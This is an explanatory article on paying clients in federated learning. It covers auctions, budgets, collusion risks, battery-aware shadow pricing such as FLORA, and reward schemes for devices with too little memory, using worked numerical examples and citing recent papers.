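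With four servers and four clients, the auction reached the best possible total benefit, while two existing market mechanisms reached 79% and 83% of it. A search algorithm with access to everyone's private information also found the optimum, and took 0.26 seconds compared with 3.09 seconds for the auction. The researchers ran the participants' calculations one after another, though in practice these would run in parallel. These results come from the paper's formulas for accuracy, time and energy, not from training models. The formulas assume that all clients hold statistically identical data, so the results don't cover the case where an expensive client has rare data.

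The auction needed three to eight repetitions. With four servers and 12 clients, each repetition involves 372 numbers, which is trivial compared with sending a model.

Clients have less reason to be honest here than in an auction with critical payments. Wang and Yen assume that participants are price-takers, who respond to the announced prices without trying to influence them. This is reasonable in a market with thousands of clients, but in a market with four, a client can push the price up by offering less data than it would like to sell. It can also learn how to do this from the new prices it sees in every repetition.

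### Limited budgets

When a server pays critical payments, the total cost depends on the bids and can't be calculated before they arrive. Suppose the server has a budget of 9 cents for two of the four devices. If all four bid, A and B cost 8 cents, which is within the budget. If C doesn't bid, D's bid sets the price, and A and B cost 16 cents.

One solution is the proportional-share rule, which *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) adapts to federated learning. When clients are equally useful, the server goes through the bids from lowest to highest and accepts each one that is no higher than the budget divided by the number of clients accepted, counting that one. It then pays each winner an equal share of the budget or the first rejected bid, whichever is lower.

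| Budget (cents) | Winners | Payment to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | A, B | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | A, B, C | 4 | 12 |
| 32 | A, B, C, D | 8 | 32 |

The server never overspends, but it needs a budget of 32 cents to include D, even though the four devices' costs add up to 15 cents. A flat payment would give the same result, because every winner receives the same price.

In the full version, Zhang and colleagues divide each client's bid by the client's reputation, a score based on past work, and clients with better reputations receive more. They also allow clients to arrive during training. The server splits arrivals into two groups by a number derived from their identities and uses each group's bids to set the maximum price for the other, so a client's bid doesn't affect its own maximum price. Earlier online auctions used the first arrivals only to learn about prices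 and rejected them all, which gave clients a reason to arrive late.

Zhang and colleagues claim truthfulness only while enough of the budget remains. Once the budget runs short, a client whose bid is within the price may still get nothing, and the order in which the server considers clients starts to matter.

### Too few bidders

Critical payments depend on the best losing bid, so they rise when competition is weak. With all four devices bidding, A and B get 4 cents each. Without C, they get 8 cents each. If D also stays out, A and B win no matter what they bid, so no critical payment exists.

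The server can limit what it pays by announcing a maximum price before it sees the bids. With a maximum of 6 cents, A and B would each get 6 cents if no other device bid. The auction stays truthful because the maximum doesn't depend on anybody's bid, but the server has to estimate clients' costs, which the auction was supposed to make unnecessary. If only one client holds a rare kind of data, the auction for those data is a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the maximum price.

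Bidders can also collude. C loses the auction for two updates anyway, so its owner gives up nothing by bidding 8 cents instead of 4. The higher bid doubles the payments to A and B, and their owners could share the extra 8 cents with C's owner. Zhang and colleagues assume that bidders don't collude. Someone who owned both A and C could raise the price without a partner, and so could an owner who registered a false second device, unless the server demands deposits or checks identities.

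If auctions are repeated and the server uses today's bids to set tomorrow's maximum price, A's honest bid of 1 cent may reduce its future payments to 1 cent. Critical payments make honesty the best choice only within a single auction, so the server should commit to not using clients' bids against them in later auctions.

### Auctions and menus compared

| | Contract menu | Auction |
|---|---|---|
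| What the server must know | The cost of each type and how common it is | What each client's update is worth, and ideally a sensible maximum price |
| What the client must do | Pick an item | Calculate its own cost and bid |
| Messages | One list out, one choice back | One announcement, one bid and one result, or several exchanges in a double auction |
| Overpayment | Grows with the differences in cost between types | Grows with the gap between the winners' bids and the best losing bid |
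| Who is left out | Types whose work is worth less than their cost plus the rent they add | Clients with high bids or low scores |

Le and colleagues add that their auction lets clients propose whatever combination of resources suits them, whereas clients can only accept or refuse a contract. This helps devices with unusual limits, which might not fit any of the contracts offered.

A server that already has good cost estimates may pay less without an auction. In the 100-client example, a flat payment of 2 cents recruits the 50 cheapest clients for 100 cents. In an auction for 50 clients, the lowest losing bid is 4 cents, from a C client, so the server pays each winner 4 cents, or 200 cents in total. If the server asked for 49 clients instead, the lowest losing bid would be a B client's 2 cents, and the total would be 98 cents. A maximum price of 2 cents would also keep the payment per client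 at 2 cents, but the server needs good cost estimates to set it.

The auction is better when the server's cost estimates are wrong. If every client's cost were twice what the server believed, the offer of 2 cents would attract only the 25 A clients, while the auction would still recruit 50, at 8 cents each.

An auction that ranks all clients together will seldom choose D, but the server can hold a separate auction for phones with a particular language setting, just as it can offer them a separate menu. If it bought updates from ten of the 25 D clients, the best losing bid would also be 8 cents, so it would pay 80 cents and no information rent. On the menu, each D round added 20 cents to the bill. The separate auction saves money only if cheaper clients cannot enter it, because an A client that could pass for a D client would win with a bid of 1 cent and be paid 8.

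## Paying battery-powered devices over many rounds

A single-round auction selects the phone that is cheapest at that moment. But battery charge links the rounds, because a phone that trains in the morning may have too little charge left to train in the evening. Selecting the cheapest phone in each round can therefore cost more than necessary over the whole series.

Suppose a project needs one update in each of ten rounds, and only devices B and C are available. B costs 2 cents a round. Its owner offers 0.5 Wh of charge and each round uses 0.1 Wh, so B can train in five rounds. C costs 4 cents a round in rounds 1 to 5 and 9 cents a round after that, because its owner's data allowance ends after round 5 whether or not C has trained.

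If the server always chooses the cheaper device, B works the first five rounds for 10 cents and C has to do the rest for 45 cents, for a total of 55 cents. With perfect foresight, the server would use C first for 20 cents and save B for the last five rounds, for a total of 30 cents.

Critical payments don't solve this problem, because they make honesty the best choice only within one auction. If B bid honestly, it would earn 4 cents a round in rounds 1 to 5 for work that costs 2 cents a round, a total surplus of 10 cents. If its owner knew about C's data allowance, B could lose those rounds on purpose by bidding 5 cents, then win the last five at 9 cents each, for a surplus of 35 cents.

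### A shadow price for battery charge

The server can save B's battery by adding a shadow price to B's cost when it compares the two devices. A shadow price reflects the future value of a limited resource. In this example, the price starts at zero, rises by 30 cents per Wh after B works and falls by the same amount after B rests, but never goes below zero. A round uses 0.1 Wh, so each step changes B's score by 3 cents.

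| Round | Shadow price (cents per Wh) | B's cost plus shadow price | C's cost | Device chosen | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | B | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 4 | C | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | B | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 4 | C | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | B | 2 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 9 | B | 2 |
| 7 | 60 | 8 | 9 | B | 2 |
| 8–10 | 90, 60, 30 | No charge left to offer | 9 | C | 27 |
| Total | | | | | 45 |

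The rule saves 10 cents without using information about future rounds. It wastes some of B's charge in the early rounds because its shadow price starts at zero and changes only in response to past rounds. A fixed shadow price anywhere between 20 and 70 cents per Wh would have produced the best result, 30 cents. A server with records from similar projects should therefore use them to set the starting price, then adjust it slowly.

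The rule also needs a hard limit on each phone's energy use. By round 9 the shadow price has fallen to 60 cents per Wh, so B's score would be 8 and the server would choose it again, even though B has already used the 0.5 Wh its owner allowed. Software on the phone should reject such requests.

### How FLORA works

Yuan and colleagues built FLORA (Federated Learning Online Randomized Auctions), an auction system based on this kind of shadow price. The server holds an auction in every time slot and then trains a model with the winners.

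1. Besides its price, amount of data and energy use, each device states the local accuracy it will provide and a battery allowance, the most energy its owner will give to the whole project.
2. The server updates every device's shadow price.
3. It assigns each device a fraction between 0 and 1, which will be the device's chance of winning.
4. It turns the fractions into yes-or-no decisions at random.
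5. The winners train the model, and the server then calculates their payments.

The server tries to minimise social cost, including its own cost of combining updates. Over all time slots, each device must satisfy an energy constraint:

sum over slots of (x × K × E) ≤ Ω

Here x is 1 if the device wins and 0 if it loses, K is the number of exchanges with the server in that slot, E is the device's energy use per exchange, and Ω is its battery allowance. The server must also recruit enough data in every slot.

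The number of exchanges, K, depends on the winner that leaves the largest share of error after its local training. If that share is δ, K is proportional to 1/(1 − δ). Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies K by five, and every winner uses five times as much energy. Selecting a low-priced device that leaves a large error can therefore drain the other winners' batteries.

**The shadow price.** With T time slots, a device's even share of its allowance is Ω/T. The update is:

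new λ = max(0, old λ + μ × (energy used − Ω/T))

λ is the shadow price and μ is the step size. In the ten-round example, B's even share is 0.05 Wh. Working uses 0.05 Wh more than that and resting uses 0.05 Wh less, so a step size of 600 gives the changes of 30 cents per Wh.

The server selects devices by computing a fraction for each one and then rounding it to 0 or 1. The fractions minimise estimated cost plus the shadow price of the energy, with a penalty for large changes from the previous slot. To round them, the server takes two devices at a time and moves their fractions in opposite directions, keeping the expected amount of data the same. For example, if two phones with equal amounts of data have fractions of 0.6 and 0.4, the first has a 60% chance of winning, and the second wins otherwise. Each device's chance of winning therefore equals its original fraction, and the payments rely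 on this.

Yuan and colleagues prove upper bounds on regret and fit. Regret is the extra social cost compared with a benchmark that knows each slot's conditions, and fit is the total amount by which devices exceed their allowances. Both grow more slowly than the number of slots, so their averages per slot approach zero. With the suggested step size, eight times as many slots raise the bound on fit about fourfold. Total overuse can still grow, which is another reason for a hard limit on the phone.

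The limit on regret is useful only if conditions change slowly. If the best selection changes a lot in every slot, the limit grows at least as fast as the number of slots and provides no useful guarantee. The benchmark is also weaker than perfect foresight, because it lets each device use no more than its even share in any slot. In the ten-round example, if devices could split a round, the benchmark would have B do half of every round, which would cost 42.5 cents, compared with 30 for the best plan.

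Yuan and colleagues simulated 10 to 80 devices over 100 hourly auctions. FLORA reduced social cost by up to 38.9% compared with random selection, 29.0% compared with a fixed price per unit of data, and 42.1% compared with a "greedy" method that chose the devices that used the least energy, whatever their price. None of these methods always takes the lowest bid, so the experiments don't show how much FLORA would save in a case like that of B and C.

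The simulated battery allowances ranged from 20 to 150 Wh, or roughly one to ten full charges of an iPhone 17 Pro. These allowances are plausible over 100 hours if owners recharge their phones, but the model doesn't include recharging. An owner who recharges every night would be better off offering a daily allowance, with a new shadow price each day.

With 80 bidders, choosing the winners took less than three seconds, but calculating payments took up to seven minutes. That is fast enough for hourly auctions but too slow for training rounds that last two or three minutes.

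### Testing FLORA's claim of truthfulness

Yuan and colleagues prove that no device gains, on average, by misstating its price. The proof covers one auction at a time, but a device can gain by losing now and winning later, as the ten-round example showed. The proof also covers only the price, although devices report their own energy use and battery allowance.

A device can earn more by misreporting its energy use. Suppose the server in the ten-round example pays critical payments. In round 6 the shadow price adds 3 cents to B's score, so B receives 6 cents, the most it could bid and still beat C's 9. In round 7 B receives 3 cents. If B reported almost no energy use in those two rounds, the shadow price would add almost nothing and B would receive nearly 9 cents each time, a total gain of about 9 cents. Overstating its allowance also helps a device win. If B claimed 1 Wh instead of 0.5, its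 even share would equal its actual use and its shadow price would never rise. The server should take energy figures from measurements of the phone model where it can.

Another weakness is that the selection step, as written, uses prices from the previous auction, while the proof assumes it uses current ones. A low bid would therefore raise a client's chance of winning the next auction without affecting the current one. The server can correct this by using the current bids, which it already has, but the bounds on regret and fit would then need rechecking.

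The payment rule needs a correction too. For a device that bids c, FLORA calculates:

r = c × x(c) + area under the curve x from c up to the maximum price

Here x(c) is the chance of winning with a bid of c. This is a standard formula for the *expected* payment in a random auction, averaged over winning and losing. But FLORA pays this amount only to winners, so they receive too little. To correct this, the server has to divide the amount by the chance of winning.

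Suppose a device that bids zero is certain to win, each cent it bids lowers its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the maximum price is 10 cents. The table shows what happens when each device bids its true cost.

| Device | Cost (cents) | Chance of winning | Formula | Profit after winning, undivided | Formula divided by chance | Profit after winning, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
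| A | 1 | 90% | 4.95 | 3.95 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| B | 2 | 80% | 4.80 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| C | 4 | 60% | 4.20 | 0.20 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 8 | 20% | 1.80 | −6.20 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

Without the division, D loses 6.20 cents whenever it wins. C also has a reason to lie. Its honest bid gives it an average surplus of 0.12 cents, but if it bid zero, it would always win, be paid 5 cents and have a surplus of 1 cent. With the division, C's honest bid gives it an average surplus of 1.80 cents, and no other bid gives it more.

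The problem is hard to see in the paper because its definition of a winner's profit subtracts the cost multiplied by the chance of winning, instead of the full cost. The plotted payments for two randomly chosen bids never fell below the bids, but a high enough maximum price can produce that result even without the division.

### Auctions that plan ahead

FLORA reacts to past energy use. In *Sustainable Federated Learning with Long-term Online VCG Auction Mechanism*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022) instead use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which choices turn out well later. They argue that treating rounds as separate auctions ignores the links between them, and that nobody has an exact formula for how the current round's selection will affect the finished model.

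A client's Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment over a long project depends on how the whole series of auctions would have gone without that client, so the server has to train another network to calculate it. Wu (2024), in *Cooperation & Competition*, starts each new network from the parameters of an existing one instead of from scratch, which halved training time. Compared with existing methods, the mechanism raised long-term social welfare (the total benefit to server and clients) by 36% and reduced payments by 37%.

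A trained network may not find the best selection, so VCG payments may no longer give clients a reason to report their costs truthfully. Before relying on such a system, an organiser should simulate clients that exaggerate their costs and check that they earn less by doing so. The participation condition here applies over the long term, so a client that leaves early might not recover its costs.

In *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the server holds a VCG auction in every round, and the value it assigns to a client's data depends on earlier rounds. The server tracks how much training each category of data has received and assigns more value to clients with data from the less-trained categories. It also multiplies a client's value by a factor below 1 for each time the client has already trained. With a factor of 0.9, a client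 that has trained five times counts for 59% of its original value.

This spreads the work among clients, much as a shadow price does, and gives a phone with a rare dialect a better chance. In simulations, the method needed 32% to 87% of the energy that other methods used to reach the same accuracy. It counts the energy used in each round but doesn't limit a client's total battery use over the whole project. A client that expects its data to become scarcer could also gain by waiting.

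### Prices that change over time

Posted prices can also change over time. *Dynamic Pricing for Client Recruitment in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zheng and Duan, 2022) studies a server that recruits clients for a fixed period and then trains the model with them. Clients arrive at random, see the current price, and accept if it covers their cost of training. The server knows the average arrival rate and the range of costs, but not any individual client's cost.

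If data lose a fraction of their value in every time slot, an early recruit contributes less by the time training starts, so the best price rises as the recruitment deadline approaches. The model's formulas imply that when data keep 90% of their value from one slot to the next, the price should rise by about 11% per slot until it reaches the highest possible cost.

The result depends on each client either accepting the offer or leaving for good. Phone owners who notice that the price rises would wait for a higher one, so a rising price suits a single recruitment drive better than daily recruitment. A longer recruitment period brings in more data but leaves less time for training, so the server also has to choose when recruitment ends.

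*OPTION*, by Pan, Lu and colleagues, sets prices for asynchronous training. A client pays a fee in credits to download the current model and earns a reward for a successful upload. The server keeps a running total of its overspending against the average budget per round. If the budget is 20 cents and the server spends 26, the total rises to 6; if it spends 15 in the next round, the total falls to 1. A high total lowers later rewards or raises fees. A similar total for each client tracks how far that client is from breaking even.

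In experiments, *OPTION* increased the number of valid updates by at least 23.97% compared with existing methods. But device owners can temporarily lose money. If a phone's battery dies while the server's records show that its owner has been paid less than their costs, the server should pay the difference immediately.

### Uncertain capacity

A server often can't predict which phones will have enough charge or a good connection. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2023) address this in *Portfolio-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Cross-Device Federated Learning* by having the server divide its reward budget among clients as an investor divides money among shares. The server uses past results to estimate how much each client improves the model, how much that improvement varies, and which clients tend to do badly together. It then looks for the division with the least variation for a given average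 improvement.

Suppose three phones are equally useful and equally variable. Two rely on the same base station and always fail together, while the third fails independently. The division that gives the steadiest results pays half the budget to the third phone and a quarter to each of the others. Paying all three equally would leave two-thirds of the budget dependent on one base station. The same problem arises when owners charge their phones at the same time of day.

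The method helps the server choose a mix of clients, but it does not give them a reason to report their costs honestly. Its formula can assign a client a negative share, which would mean the client has to pay the server, so the server must rule that out separately. A client that has rarely participated has too short a record for a good estimate.

Phones can instead decide for themselves whether they are fit to train. In *Client Selection in Federated Learning on Resource-Constrained Devices*, Dakhia and Merenda (2025) give each device a score:

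score = weight × accuracy + weight × battery level + weight × privacy

The device joins if its score reaches a threshold, and its reward is the updated model. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy, 0.4 for battery level and 0.2 for privacy, a phone with an accuracy of 0.8, a battery level of 0.9 and a privacy value of 0.5 scores 0.78. At a battery level of 0.2 it scores 0.50, so a threshold of 0.6 would keep it out. The privacy term needs correcting, because a stronger wish for privacy raises the score and makes the device more likely to join.

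A phone that skips a round to save its battery doesn't receive the new model, so an owner who wants the model has a reason to overstate the battery level. It is safer to use the battery level as a separate limit, such as never training below 30% unless the phone is charging, and to pay for the work under another scheme. The limit also prevents a high accuracy score from making up for an almost empty battery.

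### Changing a contract midway

Contract menus rest on the assumption that a client's costs stay the same until the work is finished. Tan, Tang and Yu allow for changes such as a weak battery or a lost connection. After several rounds, the server uses its observations to revise the probability that a client belongs to each type, and then offers a new contract. The new contract replaces the old one only if both sides agree.

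Suppose a phone is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable phone completes 90% of rounds and an unreliable one 50%. If the phone misses its first round, the probability that it is unreliable rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. One missed round is weak evidence for cutting the owner's pay, so the server should wait for several.

The paper's abstract reports an average utility gain of up to 45.76% over four other methods, while its introduction gives up to 32%. The right to keep the old contract protects clients from worse terms, but they may perform poorly on purpose if they learn that doing so brings an easier contract.

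A simple remedy is to let clients switch before they start work, but only to another item on the original menu. On the four-item menu for devices A to D, B chooses three rounds for 14 cents. If its battery runs low and its cost rises from 2 to 5 cents a round, the three rounds would cost it 15 cents, more than it would be paid. It can switch to one round for 8 cents and earn a surplus of 3 cents. If its cost were still 2 cents a round, switching would reduce its surplus from 8 cents to 6, so it has no reason to falsely report a low battery.

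### Paying a device that stops midway

*FedCross*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, handles users who move out of a base station's range during training. A departing device uploads its partly trained parameters for a reduced reward, and the system gives the unfinished task to another device in the area. The same arrangement would suit a phone whose battery is running low, provided it stops early enough to upload its work.

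The reduced reward should cover the cost of the work done but leave the owner a reason to finish when possible. Suppose C receives 5 cents for a full round that costs it 4. Downloading the model costs 1 cent, computing 2 and uploading 1. If C stops halfway through the computing and uploads what it has, its cost is 3 cents. Finishing would earn C a profit of 1 cent, so a partial reward of between 3 and 4 cents covers its costs without making it more profitable to stop. Half of the full reward, 2.5 cents, would not cover them, because C pays for the whole download and upload however little it computes.

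If the server cannot use partial updates, it can pay only for completed rounds and raise the price slightly. Suppose C has a 10% chance of stopping halfway, after spending 2 cents and without uploading. It then needs at least 4.22 cents per completed round to break even on average, or 6 cents if the chance is 50%. The premium is small for most phones, but it makes unreliable ones much more expensive.

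Tan, Liu and colleagues use a deposit to discourage clients from leaving. A client that wins the auction pays the deposit before training and receives a preset reward after uploading. The deposit is the preset reward minus the VCG payment. If the VCG payment is 5 cents and the preset reward is 8, the deposit is 3 cents. Raising the reward to 20 cents would raise the deposit to 15, and a client that finished would still net 5. The server can therefore raise the penalty for leaving to any level without paying finishers more.

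Owners would lose a large deposit whether their phone's battery died or they quit deliberately, so requiring one would drive away people with old phones. For short rounds, paying only for completed work is simpler. For jobs that last hours, such as training a language model, the server can pay at checkpoints, so that an owner whose phone stops loses only the pay for work done since the last checkpoint.

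## Paying devices with too little memory for the full model

Suppose device D can spare 1 GB of memory, but training the model takes 1.6 GB. D cannot train the full model whatever the reward, so the server must first give it a smaller model.

### Where the memory goes

Training keeps four things in memory:

- **Weights:** the model's parameters.
- **Gradients:** one number per parameter, which shows how to change it to reduce the error.
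- **Optimiser state:** running averages that the training method uses to set the size of each change.
- **Activations:** the intermediate results of each layer, which the device needs to calculate the gradients.

Training a model with 100 million parameters in 32-bit precision, where each number takes 4 bytes, requires 0.4 GB for the weights and 0.4 GB for the gradients. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps two running averages per parameter, which take another 0.8 GB. The total is 1.6 GB, not counting activations.

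Activations take up more memory as the input gets longer and as the device processes more examples at once. When Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for their 3-billion-parameter model and stored every intermediate result, peak memory rose from 2.3 GB for texts of 32 tokens to 4.7 GB for texts of 256, or about 10 MB for each additional token.

The training software and data also take up memory. *Q-LocalAdam* (Waykole and Lone, 2026) trained an image model with 25.2 million parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5. The weights, gradients and optimiser state came to 403 MB, but the program's peak memory was about 790 MB. The paper's method stores Adam's averages in 8 bits instead of 32, which makes the optimiser state 3.56 times smaller. It cut peak memory by 19.9% but made each training step 13.8% slower. For the 100-million-parameter model, the same method would reduce the weights, gradients and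 optimiser state from 1.6 GB to just over 1 GB, which is still too much for D.

The next table shows how much memory other changes to the job would save for that model.

| Job | Weights (GB) | Gradients (GB) | Adam (GB) | Total before activations (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Submodel of half the width | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Full model, training a fifth of the parameters | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
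| Four equal blocks in stages, last stage | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Adapter with 1% extra parameters | 0.40 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Same adapter, fixed weights in 4 bits | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Separate model with 10 million parameters | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

### Narrower submodels

Each layer of an image model consists of channels, and most weights connect a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. A submodel with half the channels in every layer keeps ½ × ½ = ¼ of these weights. Computing and uploads also fall to about a quarter. In HeteroFL, an early method of this kind, small devices always train the same first channels of each layer, and the server averages each weight over the clients that trained it.

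*Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning* (Moayedikia and Troncoso Lora, 2026) simulated 20 clients that could hold 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the model's width. A model trained with HeteroFL correctly classified 75.0% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, compared with 88.2% when every client trained the full model. On handwritten characters (EMNIST), a model trained with FjORD, a similar method, reached 79.6%, compared with 85.5% when every client trained the full model.

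These gaps don't measure what a server loses by including small devices, because the server could never reach 88.2% if some clients can't hold the full model. Measuring that loss would require a comparison with a full model trained only by the large devices, which was not among the methods tested.

The experiments also show that at least one client has to train the full model. When every client trained at most half the model's width, accuracy on EMNIST peaked at 82.2% and then fell to 9.4%. No client had trained the outer channels, so they kept their random starting values and increasingly disrupted the rest of the model. A server that can't recruit any large devices should remove those channels and use the narrow model.

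Even with some large devices, the outer channels learn only from those devices' data. FedRolex avoids this by changing which part of the model small devices train each round, but the narrow models it produces can be very inaccurate. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *FedReason* (2026), FedRolex had the best full model, with 77.29% accuracy, but its quarter-width model reached only 26.08%. If the finished model is the reward, owners whose phones can run only the quarter-width version would get little for their work.

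Cutting a model's width suits image models better than language models. *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026) warns that this can disrupt the attention patterns a language model learned before fine-tuning.

### Training part of the model at a time

A device can also keep the whole model but train only some of its parameters, as in *FedPLT* by Dabaja and El-Azouzi (2026). The fixed parameters need no gradients or optimiser state, but the device must still have enough memory for all the weights. Its gradients are more accurate than those from a narrow submodel because they are based on the full model's error. In their experiments, clients trained 71% to 82% fewer parameters and the model did about as well as with full training. With one simple network on CIFAR-10, the method beat HeteroFL by 11.84% and FedRolex by 9%.

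Staged training starts with a small part of the model and adds or moves on to other parts later. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Like Humans*, used it to fine-tune language models with 32 layers:

1. The server sorts the layers into four groups of similar layers and builds one representative layer for each group.
2. Clients train adapters on this four-layer model.
3. The server copies what each representative layer has learned to all the layers in its group.
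4. It repeats the process with 8 groups, then 16, and finally all 32 layers.

With LLaMA3.1-8B, staged training scored an average of 64.25 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.35 for ordinary federated adapter training. With the older LLaMA2-7B, it scored 42.33 compared with 40.27. Staging therefore did not reduce accuracy in these tests. But the last stage uses every layer, so a phone with room for only eight layers could join only the first two stages, which make up half of the rounds. If that phone holds rare data, later training without those data might undo some of what the model learned from them.

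With some image models, small devices can join only later in training. *Breaking the Memory Wall for Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Progressive Training* describes ProFL, a 2024 method that trains a model one block at a time and freezes each block after training it. The early blocks need the most memory because their activations are large, so more low-memory clients can join once those blocks are finished. *Heterogeneity-Aware Memory Efficient Federated Learning via Progressive Layer Freezing* (2024) reports that a similar method cut average memory use by up to 82%.

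A server that trains the model in stages should set rewards for each stage separately. If only a few large devices can train a given stage, an auction for that stage will have few bidders and high critical payments.

### Adapters for language models

The most common type of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 1 million weights, while thin matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 together have 16,000, or 1.6% as many. The shared dimension, here 8, is called the rank.

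Adapters almost eliminate the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state, but the device still has to hold the fixed weights and the activations. *CooperLLM* (2026) reports that training LLaMA-7B on texts of about 1,000 tokens takes more than 106 GB for full training and 24.6 GB with adapters. Of 200 simulated clients with 4 to 64 GB each, none could do full training and 25% could train adapters. With texts of 4,000 tokens, only 10% could train adapters.

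Some methods give weaker devices adapters of lower rank. *Fed-pilot* (2024) argues that this does not solve the memory problem, and measurements by Geyko and colleagues support that criticism. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 increased peak memory by less than 2%. Adapting only the last 24 of 36 blocks helps a slow phone but not one that is short of memory. It raised training speed by 34% to 45% but changed memory use by only about 3%, and accuracy on a film-tagging test fell from 48.8% to 47.6%.

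A phone can save far more memory by keeping most of the model in storage. Song and Tang (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, compressed the fixed weights to 4 bits and loaded each layer into memory only when it was needed. The table compares their results with those of Geyko and colleagues for texts of 256 tokens.

| Phone | Model | Peak memory | Time per text |
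|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 Pro Max | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.32 GB | 3.9 seconds |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.66 GB | 18.0 seconds |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 1.03 GB | 28.6 seconds |
| iPhone 17 Pro | SmolLM3, 3 billion | 2.4 GB | About 2.9 seconds |
| iPhone 17 Pro | Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.6 GB | Not given |

For a model with 3 billion parameters, Song and Tang's method used about a quarter of the memory and took six times as long, although the older phone accounts for part of the extra time. Loading and unpacking weights slows training, so the owner of a low-memory phone may need more pay for the same job.

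Song and Tang also tested a method that estimates gradients by slightly changing the parameters and comparing the results. It used a little less memory than their own method and each step was faster, but the model was less accurate after 100,000 steps than theirs was after 1,000.

### Exchanging predictions or splitting the model

Clients can train different models if they exchange predictions instead of weights. Each client trains a model that fits its device and uses it to label a shared set of public examples. The server then trains its own model to reproduce the clients' combined predictions, a process called distillation. For 10,000 examples and 100 possible labels, the predictions take 4 MB (10,000 × 100 × 4 bytes), compared with 400 MB for the weights of a 100-million-parameter model.

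*Adaptive Dual-Mode Distillation with Incentive Schemes for Scalable, Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Iqbal, 2025) reports a similar saving of about 99% in communication. In tests with two to ten clients, one version of the method raised accuracy by 153% over standard federated learning when clients had very different data. A gain that large is possible only if the accuracy of standard training was below 40%, so the result is weak evidence about easier cases. The method also needs public examples that resemble the clients' data. If the public collection lacked D's dialect, D's phone would have little chance to pass on what it had learned.

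Another option is split learning, in which the device trains only the first layers and the server trains the rest. *Memory-Efficient Split Federated Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning on Heterogeneous Mobile Devices* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses the number of layers to suit each phone. It cut memory use by 79% and training time by 6% compared with other methods, with similar accuracy. But the phone has to exchange activations and gradients with the server throughout training, which would be expensive for D on mobile data.

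### Setting rewards for two sizes of model

Memory differs from most private information because a device's owner can understate it but cannot get paid for overstating it. The owner of a phone with ample memory can report a low limit or fill the memory with other apps. If a phone with too little memory accepts the full model, the operating system ends the training and the server gets no update to pay for. The server therefore only has to stop owners from passing off high-memory devices as low-memory ones.

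In an invented example with two types of device, a round of training with the half-width model costs a small device 3 cents and a large one 1.5 cents. A round with the full model costs a large device 4 cents, and a small device can't train it.

To recruit small devices, the server must pay 3 cents for training the half-width model. A large device could earn a surplus of 1.5 cents from the same job, so the server must pay it at least 5.5 cents to train the full model, which covers its 4-cent cost and matches that surplus.

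| Reward for full model (cents) | Large device's surplus from full model | Its surplus from half-width model | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | Half-width |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | Half-width |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Full |

If the server offers 5 cents for training the full model, every large device will choose the half-width model and no device will train the outer channels. Saving half a cent per device could cause the kind of collapse that Moayedikia and Troncoso Lora observed.

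If the server used only large devices, it could pay them 4 cents each. Including small devices adds 1.5 cents to every large device's reward, so each small device's update really costs:

3 + 1.5 × (number of large devices) / (number of small devices)

This is 4.5 cents if the two types are equally common, but 16.5 cents if 90 of 100 devices are large. The server can avoid some of the extra cost by refusing the half-width job to phone models with plenty of memory, but this would sometimes turn away honest owners, because the memory available for training depends on the operating system and on what else is running.

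Because only large devices can misreport their memory, the server also has more freedom than with an ordinary contract menu. It could raise the full-model reward to 20 cents to attract scarce large devices, and no small device could claim it. It could also ask small devices for extra rounds. Two half-width rounds for 6 cents would give a large device a surplus of 3 cents, so the server would have to pay 7 cents for the full model to keep large devices from choosing the half-width option.

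### Paying by memory tier, work or contribution

The scheme above pays a fixed reward for each memory tier's job. A device's tier is best defined by the update it delivers before the deadline rather than by its memory size. A phone that lacks memory but trains the full model on time by using slower storage then earns the full-model reward, and a phone with unused memory earns nothing extra for it.

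Paying devices in proportion to their work seems fairer but costs more. The half-width model needs about a quarter of the full model's computing, so if a device earns 3 cents for training the half-width model, it must earn about 12 cents for training the full one.

| Basis of pay | Half-width model (cents) | Full model (cents) | Total for 50 small and 50 large devices | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
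| Memory tier | 3 | 5.5 | 425 | Large devices hide memory if the gap falls below 2.5 cents |
| Work done | 3 | 12 | 750 | Large devices receive three times their cost |
| Measured contribution | Varies | Varies | Unknown in advance | The score may reflect the device instead of its data |

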